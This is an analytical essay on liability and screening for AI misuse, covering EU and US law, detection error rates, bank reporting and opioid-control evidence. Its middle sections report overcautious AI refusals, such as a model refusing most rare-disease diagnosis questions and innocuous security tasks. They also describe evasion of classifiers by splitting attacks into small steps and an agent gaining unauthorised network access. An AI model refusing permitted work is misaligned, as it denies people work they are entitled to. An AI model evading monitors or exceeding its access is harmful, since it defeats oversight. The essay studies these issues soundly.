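From 9 December 2026, the EU will have the broadest rules under which an AI provider could share liability for misuse. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from that date, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

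Article 13 is the most important part for misuse. If a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals, which explain the articles (European Union, 2024), give the example of someone exploiting a security flaw in a product. The victim can collect the full amount from the manufacturer, who may then try to recover some of it from the wrongdoer under national law. Under residual liability, by contrast, the victim would have to pursue the wrongdoer first.

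A victim must still show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It is unsettled whether a model is defective because it wrote attack code for a criminal. Courts take account of reasonably foreseeable use, but the examples of foreseeable misuse in the recitals are lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. The recitals' explanation of when a court should presume a defect refers to lawful and readily predictable behaviour. A provider could argue that none of this covers deliberate crime. The victim could reply that the list of relevant circumstances is open-ended, and that the public expects a provider to have working safeguards against obvious criminal requests.

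The directive also covers only death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes purely financial loss. A person hurt because an attack shut down a hospital might have a claim, but the company whose servers the intruder wiped would not, nor would someone who lost their savings to AI-assisted fraud. Much of today's misuse therefore falls outside the directive.

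The directive makes evidence easier to obtain for the claims it does cover. Once the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the provider does not. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if it would be excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The provider may rebut either presumption. It cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract.

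National governments have been slow to adopt the rules. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and five with no known public progress. Five days before the deadline, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules for a while.

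A second proposal, the AI liability directive that the European Commission put forward in 2022, would have covered some of the excluded losses. It would have helped victims, including businesses, obtain evidence and prove causation in claims based on fault. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability legislation in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, was enough. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has also called the AI Act sufficient. But the Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and the fines they collect do not compensate victims.

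### Bills and lawsuits in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute on AI liability, and victims rely mostly on state tort law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm considers tort law flexible enough to apply to AI. Ohm also told senators that hacking laws may be hard to use because they require proof of intent, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

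Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers and users from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or that someone else shares the fault, so the law leaves the courts to divide liability between provider and user.

Several proposals in Congress would go further:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it, would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. When Hawley announced the plan, it made companies answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.
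- The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists claims for defective design and failure to warn among those it would allow.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, as Stone explains.

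Hawley and Murphy's bill comes closest to shared liability for misuse, but it divides responsibility by fault. If a victim lost $100,000 and the intruder could pay only $2,000, the victim might recover nothing more from a provider whose design was careless but not reckless. Residual liability would make the provider pay the remaining $98,000 without proof of recklessness.

Other drafts could displace state law. A House draft reported in June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies. Under the version reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable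 steps to prevent harm. An official's power to enforce a duty doesn't necessarily give victims the right to sue.

Victims have gone to court under existing law. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI after users had its Grok model produce sexualised images of her. In March the family of a girl wounded in the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI in British Columbia, arguing that the company knew enough about the attacker to warn the police. Grok itself produced the harmful images, so the causal link to xAI is fairly direct, whereas the family suing OpenAI has to show that a warning would have prevented the attack.

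### Proving that the model made the difference

Causation is a serious obstacle in most misuse cases. An intruder may have combined code written by a model with a public tool, a rented server and a stolen password. Hay and Spier raise a similar problem with the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, in which Timothy McVeigh used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck. If every supplier is liable, it is hard to say where liability should end.

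AI agents, which act on a user's behalf over many steps, make liability harder to assign. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines an assistant that copies itself 17 times to improve a home internet connection and consults agents from several other companies. Months later, investigators find that one of these agents gained unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, but nobody can tell which one. The paper argues that the law first needs a way to tie every AI action to an identifiable person, much as know-your-customer rules do for bank transfers.

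Liability also deters providers less when victims have trouble proving their claims. Hay and Spier assume that victims always recover their losses. If only one victim in five could win in court, the provider's expected bill in the earlier example would fall from $99.50 to $19.90. The $20 check would then reduce that bill by only $9.95, so the provider would not run it.

A provider may have logs of the request, the code and the delivery time, which are better evidence than the maker of a gun or a pill usually has. But the intruder might have succeeded without the model. One solution is to make the provider pay in proportion to the risk it added. If the model raised an attack's chance of success from 20% to 50%, it accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points, and the provider would pay 60% of the damage. Courts have occasionally accepted similarly rough shares. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*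 (1980), California's highest court let a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken recover damages from manufacturers according to their market shares, because she could not identify which one had made the pills.

### Harms larger than the provider

A provider can be judgment-proof too. If a company worth $20 billion contributed to a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, it could pay only 2 cents for each dollar of harm. Its owners would have a financial reason to spend a dollar on prevention only if that dollar avoided at least $50 of harm. Opioid companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion, mostly over many years, but a congressional committee estimated that the opioid epidemic cost nearly $1.5 trillion in 2020 alone.

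Residual liability therefore works best for harms that users can't pay for but providers can, such as the $10 million attack. For a catastrophe, someone else, usually an insurer, has to cover what the provider can't pay. US nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of cover for each site and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total, so the public still bears the risk of an accident that costs more.

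Insurance preserves the incentive to take care only if safer companies pay less. An insurer could require providers to run the $20 check, then inspect their records and raise the premiums of those that skipped it. But insurers have little data on AI misuse and none on an AI-enabled catastrophe. In late 2025 several large US insurers sought permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, so compulsory cover might be expensive or unavailable.

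The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging developers for the risk of catastrophe. When a model caused a harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. This would make developers pay before a disaster too large for them to cover. It would also require juries to estimate the probability of events that have never occurred.

### Rewards for not looking

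If liability depends on what the seller knew, a seller can protect itself by knowing less. Direct Sales would have been harder to convict if it had kept no record of Tate's orders. A provider that monitors accounts, flags suspicious ones and saves the logs creates evidence that a victim's lawyer can use, while a provider that deletes everything can claim ignorance. US courts treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed that wrongdoing was highly probable and took active steps to avoid confirming it. A company that never built a monitoring system may not meet that test.

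Strict liability largely removes this problem, because the provider owes damages whether or not it knew of the misuse. It then benefits from looking, since each intruder it finds and stops reduces what it owes. The EU directive partly achieves this by requiring courts to presume a defect if a provider withholds evidence, and its recitals apply the same presumption to a product that lacks logging required by law. Even under strict liability, a provider has some temptation to avoid keeping logs, because they also help victims prove causation.

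Where liability depends on fault, lawmakers can offer a safe harbour, which protects a company that meets a set standard of screening. US law already gives banks a narrow version, which protects them from civil lawsuits over their reports of suspicious transactions. A similar rule would let AI providers report a dangerous user without fear that the user would sue them.

A broader safe harbour would protect a provider from claims by victims of misuse, but it could discourage further precautions. In the earlier example, suppose the provider escapes all liability once it runs the $20 check. The remaining harm averages $50 per account, and the user can cover only 25 cents of it. A second check that halved the remaining risk for $10 would prevent $25 of harm, a net gain of $15 to society, but the provider would have no financial reason to run it. The standard would also have to keep up with new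 methods of misuse, or companies would keep running a check that intruders had learned to pass.

Lawmakers could instead protect a provider that screens well from punitive damages but still require it to compensate victims. Running the second check would then save the provider about $25 in expected damages, so it would have no reason to stop at the first.

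## Who can tell misuse from legitimate work

The calculations so far assume a $20 check that finds half of the risky accounts. Much of the dispute over who should prevent misuse depends on whether such a check exists. If misuse is visible in a request, or in the pattern of an account's requests, the provider can screen for it. If only facts about the buyer reveal it, such as an employer or a criminal record, somebody has to check the buyer before granting access. If neither requests nor background distinguish an intruder from a legitimate engineer, nobody can stop one without stopping the other, which leaves only liability after the harm.

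### Ten culprits in a million accounts

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, ten of which belong to people planning serious misuse. Its detector flags 90% of those ten accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. That comes to nine accounts planning misuse and about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belong to people planning misuse.

In general, the guilty share of flagged accounts is

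$$\frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,f}$$

where p is the share of all accounts that are malicious, c is the detector's catch rate and f is the rate at which it flags honest users. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add one culprit to the list and leave the 1,000 honest users on it. Cutting the false flags to 0.01% would leave only about 100 of them, and the guilty share would rise to 8%.

The same detector's flags are far more likely to be correct where misuse is common. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 requests for attack code came from intruders. With the same error rates, the detector would flag 45 intruders and about one engineer. This is a reason to screen a few dangerous kinds of request closely and leave the rest alone.

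Banning all 1,009 accounts would cut off about 111 honest users for each culprit. Staff could review the accounts instead, which would take about 500 hours at half an hour each. But a reviewer who reads the same conversation may believe the same cover story. A second check helps most when it draws on different evidence, such as a call to the user's employer. If that check caught 90% of the culprits in this group and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest users, about eight culprits and ten honest users would still be under suspicion.

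The chance of being wrongly flagged at least once also grows as a user sends more requests. A user who sends 1,000 harmless requests, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, has a 39% chance of at least one. A provider that closed accounts at the first flag would lose many of its heaviest users.

### Error rates in biology

Dangerous and beneficial biology can involve the same steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

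Classifiers are more likely to flag harmless questions by mistake when the questions are specialised. Those described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes, so part of the problem may disappear as classifiers improve.

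The rates look much lower on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to evade the new system, and none got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

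The rate of false flags can be low across all traffic but high for a small group of users. If biologists sent 1% of the requests and received all the false flags, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of their requests were wrongly flagged.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much broader safeguards. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave it eight sets of medical and biological questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Six sets produced substantial refusals:

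| Test set | Questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions with images | 400 | 8.0% |
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions in text | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedQA, in the style of US medical licensing exams | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA, on research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| PathVQA, on images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench, diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |

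Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text set. Fable 5 failed to give the right answer to 258 MedQA questions, 215 of which all three other models answered correctly. Its refusals did not closely match how dangerous the questions were. It answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, and refused a third.

Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because a missed weapon request could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still needed special approval to use the model in those fields. Okonkwo and colleagues ran their tests before the retraining.

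Fewer refusals are an improvement only if the safeguards still catch harmful requests. A low refusal rate on ordinary biology prompts can mean that a model distinguishes them well from harmful ones, or that it rarely refuses anything. *RefusalBench*, a 2026 test of 19 models on biology prompts, therefore included 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. Seven of the models refused these prompts only 9% to 73% of the time.

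OpenAI reported in 2025 that its monitor for biological and chemical threats blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests, according to CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. That figure doesn't account for users who try again after being blocked.

*BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often models refused to engage with genetic or protein sequences, some for toxins and others harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many of the toxin sequences, 76.4%, but only 6.6% of the harmless ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either kind. But a refusal doesn't prove that a model recognised a toxin, since the model may decline anything that looks like sensitive biology.

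At Opus 4.8's refusal rates, if one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, the model would refuse about 86 harmless sequences for each toxin it refused. A DNA supplier could have a specialist review each refusal, but a chatbot must answer in seconds, which leaves no time for review.

### Error rates in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, what a provider usually doesn't know is whether the user has permission to do the work. Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. It blocks ransomware and similar tools for everyone, because they help attackers far more than defenders, and aims to allow work such as repairing known flaws. The engineer's request for attack code falls into a category called high-risk dual use, where Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Users can't prove either in a request, so Fable 5 blocks the whole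 category for general users.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report it published with Fable 5.1 in September, says that the safeguards flagged every example in a set of harmful cyber requests. For general users, however, that set includes high-risk dual-use requests, which can come from security engineers as well as intruders. A classifier must block both to get a perfect score, so the result shows that it can detect attack techniques but not that it can distinguish attackers from engineers.

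To measure how often its models block honest users, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5. However, the language model would mislabel an intruder with a convincing defensive story as a defender.

Safeguards can block a lot of legitimate work, as they did when Fable 5 launched in June. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", SC Media reported. The blogger thezvi estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and AI development together triggered on about 5% of ordinary queries. That is 100 times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for weapons safeguards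 alone.

Anthropic uses the kind of code a user supplies as one clue to whether the work is legitimate. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the readable form of a program, but not in compiled code, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often don't. The rule still blocks an honest analyst who has to examine an old program whose source is lost, and it lets an attacker study any software whose source is public.

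Models make fewer mistakes when the request is clear. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, without the extra classifiers, on plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. With the Claude app's instructions, the model responded safely to 99.5% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. Without them, it responded safely to 94.7% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones.

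A provider can also make its mistakes less harmful. OpenAI argues that choosing only between answering and refusing works poorly in biology and cybersecurity, because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one is not. A provider can give a partial answer, such as offering a scanner instead of attack code, without deciding whether the user is honest.

### What happens to banks' reports

US banks have reported suspicious customers for decades, and their experience indicates what a similar duty might produce for AI. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects the reports. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022.

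The review doesn't say what share of them investigators read or used. GAO (2024), the audit office of Congress, found that the government does not collect comprehensive data on financial crime across its law enforcement agencies. The available figures give only a partial picture:

- About 20,000 of the reports named people under investigation in five FBI programmes, or roughly 0.4% of the total. Other agencies use the reports too, so the full share is higher.
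- Of the investigations that the tax agency's criminal division opened, 11.7% began with a bank filing of some kind. Suspicious activity reports accounted for 89.3% of those, so they started about one investigation in ten.
- In 88.6% of the division's new cases, banks had filed at least one report of some kind on the main subject.

Reports therefore seem to support existing cases more often than they reveal new ones. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, uses the tax agency's figures to argue for abolishing the system. The comparison in the title is unfair because most of the 28.7 million are routine reports of large cash transactions. Counting only the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, the rate would still be about one investigation per 17,000 reports. That estimate covers a single agency and assumes the agency opened as many cases as in earlier years.

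In a survey of about 1,400 users of the database, 90% said it helped them identify new leads. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the survey less useful, and people who value the database may have been more likely to answer.

Banks have good reason to report defensively, filing whenever in doubt so that nobody can accuse them of missing something. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, while an unnecessary report brings a bank little trouble beyond the paperwork. BuzzFeed News, which helped lead the FinCEN Files investigation into leaked reports, found that a bank could flag a payment, process it anyway and keep the fee with little risk of prosecution. Its sources said nobody ever read most of the reports. These findings don't show how many reports are defensive.

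An AI provider under the same pressure would report all 1,009 flagged accounts and leave the police to find the nine culprits. With a billion accounts and the same rates, it would file about a million reports. A duty to report every unresolved suspicion, as in *Masters*, works better for a distributor that supplies a limited number of registered pharmacies.

### What each party can see

A provider, an employer and a public authority hold different parts of the evidence.

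| Evidence | Provider | Employer | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of requests | Yes, while the model runs and for as long as it keeps records | On company accounts, if it keeps logs | Usually only through a report or a legal demand |
| Permission for the work | Only what the user says or submits | Yes, for its own systems and contracts | Rarely |
| Similar activity elsewhere | Across its own customers | Among its own staff | Across companies, if they report it |
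| Criminal records and intelligence | Little beyond public information | Some, through background checks | Yes |
| Damage from an attack | Seldom | On its own systems | When victims come forward |

The employer can settle the engineer's case most easily, because it knows whether it ordered the test. That doesn't help when the user works alone, or when the company exists to carry out attacks. A provider is better placed to notice 20 accounts probing the same target, though it may not know whether the target objects. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of running models. Fifteen already had a basis in commercial technology, but Ansari judged them ready only against users of low to medium capability.

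A public authority can ask companies what they know about a particular suspect. US agencies do this with banks under Section 314(a). In fiscal 2025 they sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people or organisations and received 64,259 positive responses, according to FinCEN. Because the search begins with people already under suspicion, it largely avoids the problem of picking out rare cases from a large population. A similar system for AI would find a known criminal's account, but not a first-time offender's. It would also let the state learn which AI services a person uses, so it would need strict limits.

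### When the provider keeps no records

Some business customers insist on zero data retention, which means the provider deletes their requests and answers after processing them. The provider can still screen each exchange while the model runs, but it can't connect exchanges later, so it loses most of the evidence it would need to review an account as a whole. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, and that theft of customers' login details is hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

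An attack divided into small tasks, like the one Anthropic found in 2025, may pass a classifier at every step. A provider that had deleted its record of each task could not reconstruct the attack afterwards. If the victim later sued, neither side could recover the provider's copy of the exchange.

For these reasons, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period with Fable 5. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept, because letting an outside company store legal, medical or financial data brings contractual and regulatory duties.

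In September 2026 Anthropic announced an alternative in which the customer stores the records in its own cloud account and can hold the encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse. The systems send flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the data. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases that autumn and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

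Sending flagged activity to the customer for review gives the decision to the party that knows what work it authorised. A bank can quickly find out whether an employee had permission to run an attack tool or whether a thief was using the account. The arrangement works badly if the customer is the culprit, because the customer is then reviewing its own conduct. Customers also see only their own traffic, so they cannot tell whether the same pattern has appeared at other companies.

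Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so they don't represent the whole market. A small firm may have nobody qualified to review the flags.

### Measurements that would settle the question

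Providers would first have to estimate how common misuse is. OpenAI already estimates what proportion of a model's outputs would break its policies if no other safeguards were in place. But this estimate doesn't give the number of malicious users, because one person can produce thousands of outputs.

Random samples of accounts would work for common abuses such as petty fraud but would be impractical for rare ones. If ten accounts in a million were malicious, reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

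Independent testers could measure how often a provider catches rare misuse by opening accounts, behaving like realistic intruders for several weeks and recording how many of those accounts the provider detected. Other testers would do authorised work that looked similar. The provider's ordinary staff should not know which accounts were tests. Results would have to be reported separately for biology and cybersecurity, and for professionals and the general public, because averages hide large differences between these groups.

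Providers could also publish how many flagged accounts a reviewer confirmed as misuse, how many they restored on appeal, and how many remained unclear. A reviewer who sees only the text can repeat the classifier's mistake, so some cases would need checks with employers, victims or the police.

An experiment could help decide between screening and licensing. Reviewers would judge the same test accounts three times, first from the requests alone, then with the employer's answer about permission, and finally with public records as well. If they could already tell intruders from engineers at the first stage, licensing would add little. If their accuracy rose sharply at the second or third stage, the case for checking buyers would be much stronger, and the size of each rise would indicate whether an employer or a public authority should do the checking. If reviewers still couldn't tell the two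 groups apart at the end, neither kind of check would justify turning away honest users.

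## What drug controls show about displacement to other suppliers

Even an error-free check would prevent no misuse if everyone it turned away could get the same thing from another supplier. Economists have measured this displacement closely in the US markets for opioid painkillers and methamphetamine, where official records cover legal shipments, overdose deaths and raids on illegal laboratories. Some controls in these markets reduced supply for years, while others mostly changed where people got their drugs.

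### How pass-through works

Suppose the DEA closes a pharmacy that sells 1,000 opioid pills a month. If its customers then buy 600 a month from other pharmacies in the county, total supply falls by 400 and pass-through is 40%. If they replace all 1,000, pass-through is zero. Pass-through can also exceed 100%. If the customers replace none of the pills, and the closure makes other pharmacists so cautious that they sell 200 fewer, total supply falls by 1,200 and pass-through is 120%.

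Donahoe, in *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis*, calculates it as

$$\theta = \frac{\alpha + \gamma}{\alpha} \times 100\%$$

where α is the change in the closed supplier's own sales and γ is the change in everyone else's sales in the same county. In the first example, α is −1,000 and γ is +600.

This measure counts only legal shipments to one area. It leaves out customers who drive to another county or switch to heroin, so high pass-through can hide a lot of displacement. Researchers also look at overdose deaths and street prices. The price of the remaining illegal supply should rise if users struggle to replace what they have lost, so if it stays the same, they have probably found another source.

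### Closing lax suppliers

Donahoe studied 540 federal actions between 2006 and 2014 that shut down opioid suppliers for widespread misconduct. The suppliers were 401 prescribers (almost all doctors), 125 pharmacists or pharmacies, and 14 distribution facilities. Donahoe matched the actions to federal records of oxycodone and hydrocodone shipments and compared counties where closures happened at different times, adjusting for anything that affected a whole state in a given quarter.

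Pass-through averaged 146% for pharmacy closures (95% confidence interval: 93% to 198%). Other pharmacies in the county did not pick up the lost sales and may even have cut back, though this extra deterrence is uncertain because the interval includes 100%. The result is still far from full displacement.

For distributors, pass-through was only 38% (interval: 20% to 56%), because many pharmacies that lost one distributor ordered from another. Donahoe ranked pharmacies by risk, measured by how closely they resembled the ones that the DEA had shut down. Pass-through was 24% for the lowest-risk pharmacies and 95% for the riskiest tenth, which found almost nobody else willing to supply them. That tenth accounted for 47% of the total effect of the distributor closures. The closures therefore sharply reduced supply to suspicious pharmacies and left most of the others with enough stock.

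The 95% figure shows that the riskiest pharmacies couldn't find another distributor, but their customers may still have found another pharmacy. The average for distributors rises from 38% to 117% without the statistical adjustment for state-wide changes. Donahoe prefers the lower figure because some states tightened their own rules at about the same time, and the higher one probably includes some of the effect of those rules.

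### Why closing one supplier can matter

Donahoe also offers a model of when a closure should reduce supply. Suppose a doctor gives a weight *a* to the patient's health and 1 − *a* to profit. The doctor will write a harmful prescription if

$$(1-a)\,\pi > a\,h$$

where π is the profit and h is the harm to the patient. If the profit is $200 and the harm is equivalent to $1,000, only doctors whose *a* is below one sixth will write it. When every doctor in a county is below that line, closing one practice changes nothing, because the patients can go to any of the others. When only one doctor is below it, everyone who wants pills for non-medical use ends up at the same practice, and closing it leaves them without a prescriber.

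Pharmacies differ in a similar way. Suppose the most lenient pharmacy in town fills prescriptions with up to a 90% chance of being illegitimate, and the next most lenient stops at 60%. Closing the first blocks the prescriptions between 60% and 90%, while those below 60% move to its competitors. The effect lasts only if no new lax supplier opens, and the profits might tempt someone to open one.

Mingo County in West Virginia resembled the second kind of market. Between 2006 and 2014, distributors shipped more than 43 million opioid pills there, about 1,600 for each of its 26,839 residents. Three pharmacies and three clinics accounted for much of this. After the first raids, on two of the clinics and one of the pharmacies, shipments to the county fell by 73% in a little over two years, and other suppliers did not replace the lost shipments. Mathur, who also studied the county, estimates that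 the federal investigation reduced opioid prescribing by at least 30%.

Such closures were rare. Nearly half of US counties had none, and Donahoe estimates that all 540 together reduced national opioid supply by only 4%. The DEA tended to act near cities where it had staff, so enforcement was far more common in Florida than in the Appalachian counties with some of the worst problems.

### Two studies of the effect on deaths

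Fewer pills could still mean more deaths if users turned to heroin, which has no quality control and which people usually inject. Donahoe found no detectable rise in heroin deaths and estimated that the closures prevented 5,948 drug deaths.

Soliman (2025) found in *Disrupting drug markets* that action against a single doctor reduced opioid dispensing in the county by 10%, and that the decline grew over time with no offsetting rise nearby. But many users switched to heroin. In *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (American Economic Association, 2025), an interview about the study, Soliman says there were two fewer prescription opioid deaths for each additional heroin death. The street price of diverted pills rose by roughly 30% to 40%, which suggests that they had become harder to get.

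| | Donahoe | Soliman |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2006 to 2014 | 2006 to 2014 |
| Actions studied | 540 closures of prescribers, pharmacies and distributors | About 200 actions against doctors and 45 against pharmacies |
| How actions qualified | Any publicly reported federal closure for widespread misconduct | DEA proposal to revoke a licence after an audit |
| Heroin deaths | No detected rise | Up about 50% after action against a doctor |
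| All overdose deaths | Down | Down after action against a doctor |

The 50% rise started from a low base. In one set of estimates in Soliman's online appendix, heroin deaths increased by 0.37 per 100,000 residents, compared with an average of 0.64, while deaths from other opioids fell by 0.78. The fall in total overdose deaths is less certain than the fall in dispensing. Across four versions of the analysis, the estimated fall in deaths ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 per 100,000, but it is statistically significant at the 5% level in only one.

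### Why they disagree about heroin

Donahoe's and Soliman's findings conflict less than they seem to. Donahoe's main analysis rules out a rise in heroin deaths larger than 54% of the fall in prescription opioid deaths. Soliman found one extra heroin death for every two fewer prescription opioid deaths, or 50%, which is just under that limit. Donahoe's estimate is therefore consistent with no switch to heroin, but also with one about as large as Soliman found.

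A second test in Donahoe's study is harder to reconcile with Soliman's result. After the 100 largest disruptions to a county's supply, opioid shipments fell by 29% and prescription opioid deaths by 20%, while heroin deaths did not change over the next two years. The test rules out a rise in heroin deaths larger than 8% of the fall in prescription opioid deaths.

Timing is a plausible but unproven explanation for part of the difference. All 100 disruptions came from distributor closures, and most date from late 2007, when the DEA suspended three facilities owned by Cardinal Health. The wider shift from prescription opioids to heroin began around 2010. In a 2011 assessment cited by Donahoe, the DEA found that growing production in Mexico was bringing heroin to places that had not had it before. Many people who lost their supply in 2007 may not have known where to buy heroin.

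When Soliman compares the affected counties only with closely matched ones, the estimated rise in heroin deaths is slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant. But the estimate stays significant when Soliman leaves out Florida, so that state's unusual crackdown does not explain the result. Donahoe suggests that visible enforcement might deter heroin dealers as well as doctors. Such deterrence could explain why closures had a different effect from new rules or new pills, but not why two studies of enforcement disagree.

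Neither study provides much evidence about fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid that spread mainly after 2013. Users who lose a supply of pills today face a more dangerous alternative than users did in 2008.

### Where pharmacy customers go

Soliman found more displacement after action against pharmacies than after action against doctors. Dispensing fell locally, but an increase slightly farther away offset the decline. In the year after the DEA acted, sales at the average sanctioned pharmacy fell by 76.7%, while sales at the average pharmacy that had just begun to look suspicious rose by 109.6%. Heroin deaths in the county rose by 1.1 per 100,000, with no detectable change in total drug deaths. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only about 45 actions.

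Soliman told the American Economic Association that, according to a former DEA official, doctors who overprescribe tend to work alone, while rogue pharmacists seem to belong to larger criminal networks. A network that loses a member can send that member's customers to another. Soliman could not test this explanation.

These results seem to contradict Donahoe's pass-through of 146% for pharmacies, but Donahoe counts sales in the same county, while Soliman looks up to 100 miles away. Some clients of Sav-Rite, one of the pharmacies that supplied Mingo County, came from hundreds of miles away. Donahoe repeated the analysis for commuting zones, groups of counties that share a job market, and still found high pass-through. But that version could not adjust for state-wide changes, and a commuting zone may be too small to capture such long trips.

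*Anatomy of Opioid Diversion* (Gui, Qin and Xiao, 2025) uses displacement to estimate how much misuse there was. A patient with a genuine prescription can easily switch to another pharmacy, but a person misusing opioids needs one that will ignore signs of misuse. Sales that disappear from an area after a pharmacy closes were therefore probably for misuse. In ten states between 2008 and 2010, opioid shipments within five miles of a closed pharmacy fell by 5%, while its local rivals sold only about 1% more.

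Using a model built on this idea, they estimated that more than half of the opioids that pharmacies dispensed in those states went to non-medical use. They then simulated closing the ten most suspicious pharmacies in every county. Diverted supply fell by more than a quarter, but a rise in black-market use offset over a third of the fall in non-medical use through pharmacies. Nobody observes black-market sales directly, so this figure depends on the model's assumptions about how users choose. Places with a large estimated black market later had more opioid deaths, which gives the figure some outside support.

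### Controls that reach every user

Closing a rogue clinic mainly affects the people who use it. Other controls change the drug or the rules for everyone, including patients who take it as prescribed and people who are already addicted.

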